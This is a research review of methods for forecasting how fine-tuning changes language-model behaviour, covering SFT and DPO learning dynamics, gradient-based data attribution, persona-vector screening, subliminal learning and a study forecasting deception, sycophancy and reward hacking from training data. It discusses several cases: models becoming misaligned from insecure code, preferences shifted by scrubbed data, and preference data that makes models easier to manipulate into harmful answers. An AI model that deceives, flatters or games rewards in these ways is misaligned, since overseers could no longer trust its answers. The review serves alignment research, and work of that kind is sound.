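In SFT, a rephrased version of a training answer should have a large kernel value with the original. The rephrased version's probability should therefore rise at first, then fall as G shrinks and the original takes up more of the total probability. A random sequence of words should have a kernel value near zero, and its probability should fall throughout. Both predictions held, and the probability of the correct answer to a different training question also kept rising, which might explain why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from another.

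These predictions give the direction of a change but not its size. They also rely on judging the size of K by how similar two texts look, so the results support the general account more than they test the formula.

The rule also helps explain why the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers often fall during preference optimization with DPO, even though DPO raises the first relative to the second. Suppose a model chooses among three answers with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and training pushes down the log-probability of the 2% answer. With a step size of 1, the scores change by 0.90, 0.08 and −0.98, and the new probabilities are about 95.9%, 3.8% and 0.3%. The most likely answer gains almost 6 points, mostly from the 8% answer, which training did not push down. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that it is stronger when the rejected answer is initially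 less likely.

The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If each answer were a single token with an independent score, the two pushes would cancel on every other answer's score, and the preferred answer would become more likely. But real answers contain many tokens. Once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, the downward push acts in contexts that occur only in the rejected answer, where no upward push offsets it, and K spreads the push's effects to other contexts. Whether the preferred answer becomes less likely therefore depends on K as well as on the squeezing effect.

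In the DPO runs, none of the response types that Ren and Sutherland tracked became more likely. The probability went to the model's top choice at each position. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

Other researchers had already reported that preferred answers lose probability, so this part of the work explains a known result. The proposed remedy, however, tested a prediction. If unlikely rejected answers cause the squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then ordinary DPO. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained in the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

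Later work also predicts only a short way ahead. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to the downward push, which makes errors grow quickly along directions of high curvature, and proposes another remedy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and defines a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update. The score must be recalculated at every iteration because GRPO generates new answers each time.

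### Tracing behaviour back to data

Data attribution uses the same products of derivatives to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Pruthi and colleagues, whom Ren and Sutherland cite, did this in 2020 by following gradient descent through training. If ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss on a test input x, the estimated influence of a training example x′ is

Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(x; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(x′; θₜ),

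where the sum runs over saved checkpoints θₜ. A positive value means that training on x′ reduced the loss on x.

This formula uses checkpoints from a completed run, so it can explain the run's effects only afterward. To make a forecast, a developer could keep only the first term, calculated at the starting weights, but that term can miss the most important effects. In the earlier example f = a(1 + b), where b also controls refusals, attribution at the starting weights would give the training data zero influence on refusals, because only later steps change b.

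*Patterning* (2026) works backward from a desired form of generalization to the data that would produce it. The method measures how strongly a network's internal structures respond to small changes in the weight given to different data, then uses these measurements to choose a new weighting. Reweighting the data predictably changed the structures that formed during training. However, the theory behind the method treats learning as Bayesian inference, and gradient descent on a large language model may behave differently.

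### Screening data with activations

Activations are much smaller than gradients, so they offer a less expensive way to inspect a dataset. Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors uses them to find directions for traits such as malice and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. Researchers prompt a model to display a trait and then to display its opposite, and use another model to discard answers that fail to do so. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

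v = h₊ − h₋.

Adding v to the model's activations makes the trait stronger. To screen a dataset, a developer can run its responses through the model and measure how far the activations lie along v. If v represents sycophancy and these activations lie further along it than those for the model's own answers, training on the dataset should make the model more sycophantic. This method predicts how a trait will have changed by the end of training, but only if someone has chosen that trait in advance.

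In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard procedure also could not extract a direction for some traits, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. Some pairs of vectors interfered when combined. The paper leaves open whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning, and forecasting requires a vector to keep its meaning as the model changes.

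Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a similar idea numerically. They averaged the activations at the last token of each training example, added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and used the answers to predict its behaviour after fine-tuning. Some of the datasets exploited subliminal learning, in which training on apparently unrelated text shifts a model's preferences. For example, they removed every recognizable reference to Ronald Reagan from one dataset, but fine-tuning on it still led Qwen3-14B to name him as its favourite leader.

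These are their results for that model. The first four rows give the share of answers that named the target as a favourite, and the others give the share of attacks that produced unsafe answers.

| Training data | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
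| Instructions that include safety topics | 40.75% | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 40.75% | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 45.40% | 44.85% |

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the method with keyword searches and GPT-4o's reading of the data, neither of which detected any of the four shifts in preference. A harder baseline is to assume that fine-tuning changes nothing. The forecast is closer than that assumption in five of the eight rows. It has the wrong direction for New York City and misses most of the change for Reagan. (Fine-tuning on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the preference for New York City, so the cause may not have been in the dataset's content.)

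The forecasts were also not blind, because the researchers tried multiples of the average from 0 to 8 and reported the best result.

An average also doesn't reflect how long training will last. For the Reagan data, the highest forecast was between 17.6% and 21.4% whether the average came from 4 examples or 256, while the real run used 8,747. Training on only four examples would presumably have had a much smaller effect, but the method can't distinguish that run from the real one.

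### Forecasting misalignment by reading the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of forecasts so far. They fine-tuned 17 models on datasets from a collection of 32 and measured 16 kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each forecast is the probability that a given dataset will increase a given failure in a given model. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes.

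Their forecaster does not use the model's weights or derivatives. It combines four numbers:

1. how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
2. how coherently the dataset encourages that failure, as rated by a language model that has searched through the data
3. the highest such rating for any of the 16 failures
4. how often the target model already showed the failure before fine-tuning

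The test held out the five most capable models and a set of datasets, so every test case involved a new model and new data. The main score was AUROC, the chance that a case where the failure increased received a higher forecast than a case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The forecaster scored 0.801, while the best of 17 frontier models asked directly scored 0.653. An open model trained on the forecasting task scored 0.682. Models asked to predict the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

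The probabilities were less impressive. The failure increased in about 22% of test cases, so always predicting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.172. Chen, Lee and colleagues' forecaster had an error of 0.134, roughly a fifth lower.

Nearly all of the data-specific information came from the third number, the strongest push towards any failure. The forecaster therefore mostly detects datasets that look corrupt in some respect and predicts that they will cause failures generally. This works because misalignment often spreads beyond the topic of the training data, but it gives little indication of which failures will occur.

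The failures were also measured with multiple-choice questions. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to remove examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, models trained on the remainder gave fewer bad multiple-choice answers. But in open conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit over no filtering was within the margin of error. All the training was SFT on 1,000 examples at a time, so the results may not carry over to larger datasets or reinforcement learning.

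For preference optimization, a simple formula gives the ideal end point without any kernel. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the known result that maximizing reward with a KL penalty leads to

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If one answer earns 0.2 more reward than another and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e², or about 7.4. If preferred answers also tend to be more flattering, the reward includes a bonus for flattery that nobody intended.

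Bhalla and colleagues look for such bonuses before training by finding interpretable features that differ between preferred and rejected answers. With this method they found that training on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers than they had been after SFT. The method produces hypotheses about what the data teaches, which developers then have to check. The formula also treats every prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. The model's behavior on prompts outside the training data depends on how it generalizes, so predicting that behavior still requires the kernel or something like it.

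### The kernel comes from pretraining

K contains the model's derivatives at its pretrained weights. Measuring K lets someone calculate the effect of a training step, but does not explain why the model has those derivatives. If every prediction depends on K, the difficult part of the theory may be explaining how pretraining produces them.

Persona vectors depend on pretraining too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found usable directions after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the model after SFT, DPO and RLVR, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Results were similar for Apertus-8B. A developer who screens fine-tuning data with such a vector therefore relies on a direction that existed long before fine-tuning.

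*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* covers both stages for diagonal linear networks, in which each input's coefficient is built from products of two layers' weights. After pretraining, the theory keeps the first layer's weights but resets the second layer to a fixed size γ, and arranges the network so that its output starts at zero. Fine-tuning then continues until the network fits the new data exactly. Many sets of coefficients would fit. Training selects the set with the lowest total cost, where a coefficient b costs

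(s/4) × [1 − √(1 + u²) + u arcsinh(u)], with u = 2b/s,

and

s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (p/c)²)) + γ².

Here p is the input's coefficient after pretraining and c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. λ ranges from −1, when the second layer's initial weights are much larger than the first layer's, to 1, when the reverse is true. A large s makes an input easy to use.

When c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, raising the new coefficient to 1 adds a penalty of about 0.083 for an input with a pretrained coefficient of 3, and about 2.95, or 36 times as much, for an input that pretraining did not use. If either input could explain the new data, fine-tuning would rely mostly on the one that pretraining used. Changing λ to −0.99 leaves the pretrained network's function the same but reduces the ratio between the penalties to about 3.

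The theory describes four regimes. In "rich" training, the network learns features and tends toward solutions that use few inputs, while "lazy" training spreads its changes over many inputs.

| Regime | When it occurs | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1 and γ near 0 | A few inputs, whether or not pretraining used them |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c near 0 and λ near 1 | Inputs that pretraining used, with little adaptation |
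| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Large c or γ | Small changes spread over all inputs |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Small c and γ with intermediate λ | A few of the inputs that pretraining used |

No setting gives both the strongest bias toward familiar inputs and the strongest bias toward using few inputs. When doubling an input's pretrained coefficient halves the penalty for using it, doubling its new coefficient must quadruple the penalty, which makes the network less likely to rely heavily on any one input.

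The best regime therefore depends on how the two tasks are related. The theory predicts that the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime will do best when both tasks use the same inputs, and that the rich, pretraining-independent regime will do best when they use different ones. If the new task needs only some of the old inputs, the intermediate regime should do best. Simulations of diagonal networks agreed with the predicted errors, which came from a non-rigorous but well-tested method from statistical physics.

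For a more realistic test, the researchers pretrained an image network on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with 50 random splits. Making the early layers' initial weights smaller improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and making all the weights larger reduced it. Shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning helped with medium amounts of data. These effects were in the predicted direction, but individual settings did not always rank consistently, and the researchers did not control how many features the tasks shared. The theory also resets the output layer, which most post-training of language models keeps.

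The formula supports the objection, since p, c and λ all describe pretraining. But in this model, s depends on pretraining only through the first layer's final weights, so someone with a copy of the pretrained network could calculate s from those weights without knowing how the network was trained.

### Is a measurement enough?

A developer who wants to predict whether a dataset will damage a particular model may need only to measure K, without deriving it from theory. Similarly, an engineer can use a steel beam's measured stiffness to predict how far it will bend without deriving that stiffness from atomic physics. Some quantities calculated from the starting model have already been useful. In Awasthi and colleagues' small networks, spillover followed the overlap between derivatives, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the kernel's condition number before training to predict how well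 low-rank adapters would perform.

The comparison with steel has limits. One measurement of stiffness covers many different loads, while K has a separate value for every pair of inputs and outputs, and a developer has to measure it again for each new model. How much these limits matter depends on what the forecaster has access to.

Anyone with the pretrained weights can calculate the model's derivatives and activations for any input. These calculations give the most detailed predictions, at least for the first steps of fine-tuning, but outsiders cannot do them for closed models.

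A forecaster that sees only the training data can work on closed models, as *Alignment Forecasting* largely does, but it must give the same answer for every model. This is a serious restriction, because the same insecure code made some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models misaligned but not others. Adding a short trial run can help. For benchmark performance, *TuneAhead* (2026) combines dataset statistics with brief probe runs, and *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) compares predictors that use descriptions of the data, signals from a partial run, or both. A forecast from a partial run comes later and takes more compute, much like extrapolating RL from its first steps. *TuneAhead* also warns against using its method as a safety filter, since the method does not assess whether the training content is harmful.

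A model that has not yet been pretrained has no kernel to measure. The objection is strongest here, because a forecaster has to know how pretraining will shape the model's response to later training. The theory of diagonal networks predicts this effect in a toy case. For language models, the closest test is Chen, Lee and colleagues' use of weaker models to predict stronger ones, but the stronger models already existed, and the forecaster used their answers from before fine-tuning.

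### The price of a forecast and the untested inputs

A forecast is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources than the run or avoids some harm that the run would cause. The activation method took 449 seconds for the panda data on Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 seconds (42 minutes) for fine-tuning. A developer with one dataset could therefore train the real adapter and test it directly. Forecasts save more when there are hundreds of candidate datasets or when training takes a lot of compute. Chen, Lee and colleagues add that forecasting lets developers change the data before they create a misaligned model.

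Gradients are less practical. Calculating one for every training example takes about as much computation as a full pass of training, because most of the computation in training goes into the same gradients. Storing them is even harder. One gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so 10,000 would need 140 terabytes without compression. Calculating and storing gradients is worthwhile mainly if developers can reuse them to compare many selections of data.

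Even with these savings, developers still have to choose what to predict. Calculating K(x, x′) requires an input x, a persona vector requires a named trait, and Chen, Lee and colleagues' forecaster requires a failure from a list. Bhalla and colleagues' method can find features of the data that nobody thought to name, but it does not show how those features will affect behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Developers with access to the weights could also search for prompts whose outputs are unusually sensitive to the expected update, but they would need a good estimate of that update and could search only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

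Chen, Lee and colleagues propose leaving some failures out of the forecaster's training and checking whether it can still recognize datasets that cause them. This would test only failures that the researchers knew how to measure. A forecaster given the archaic bird names could have correctly predicted no increase in deception, sycophancy or reward hacking, but failed to predict that the model would start answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century.
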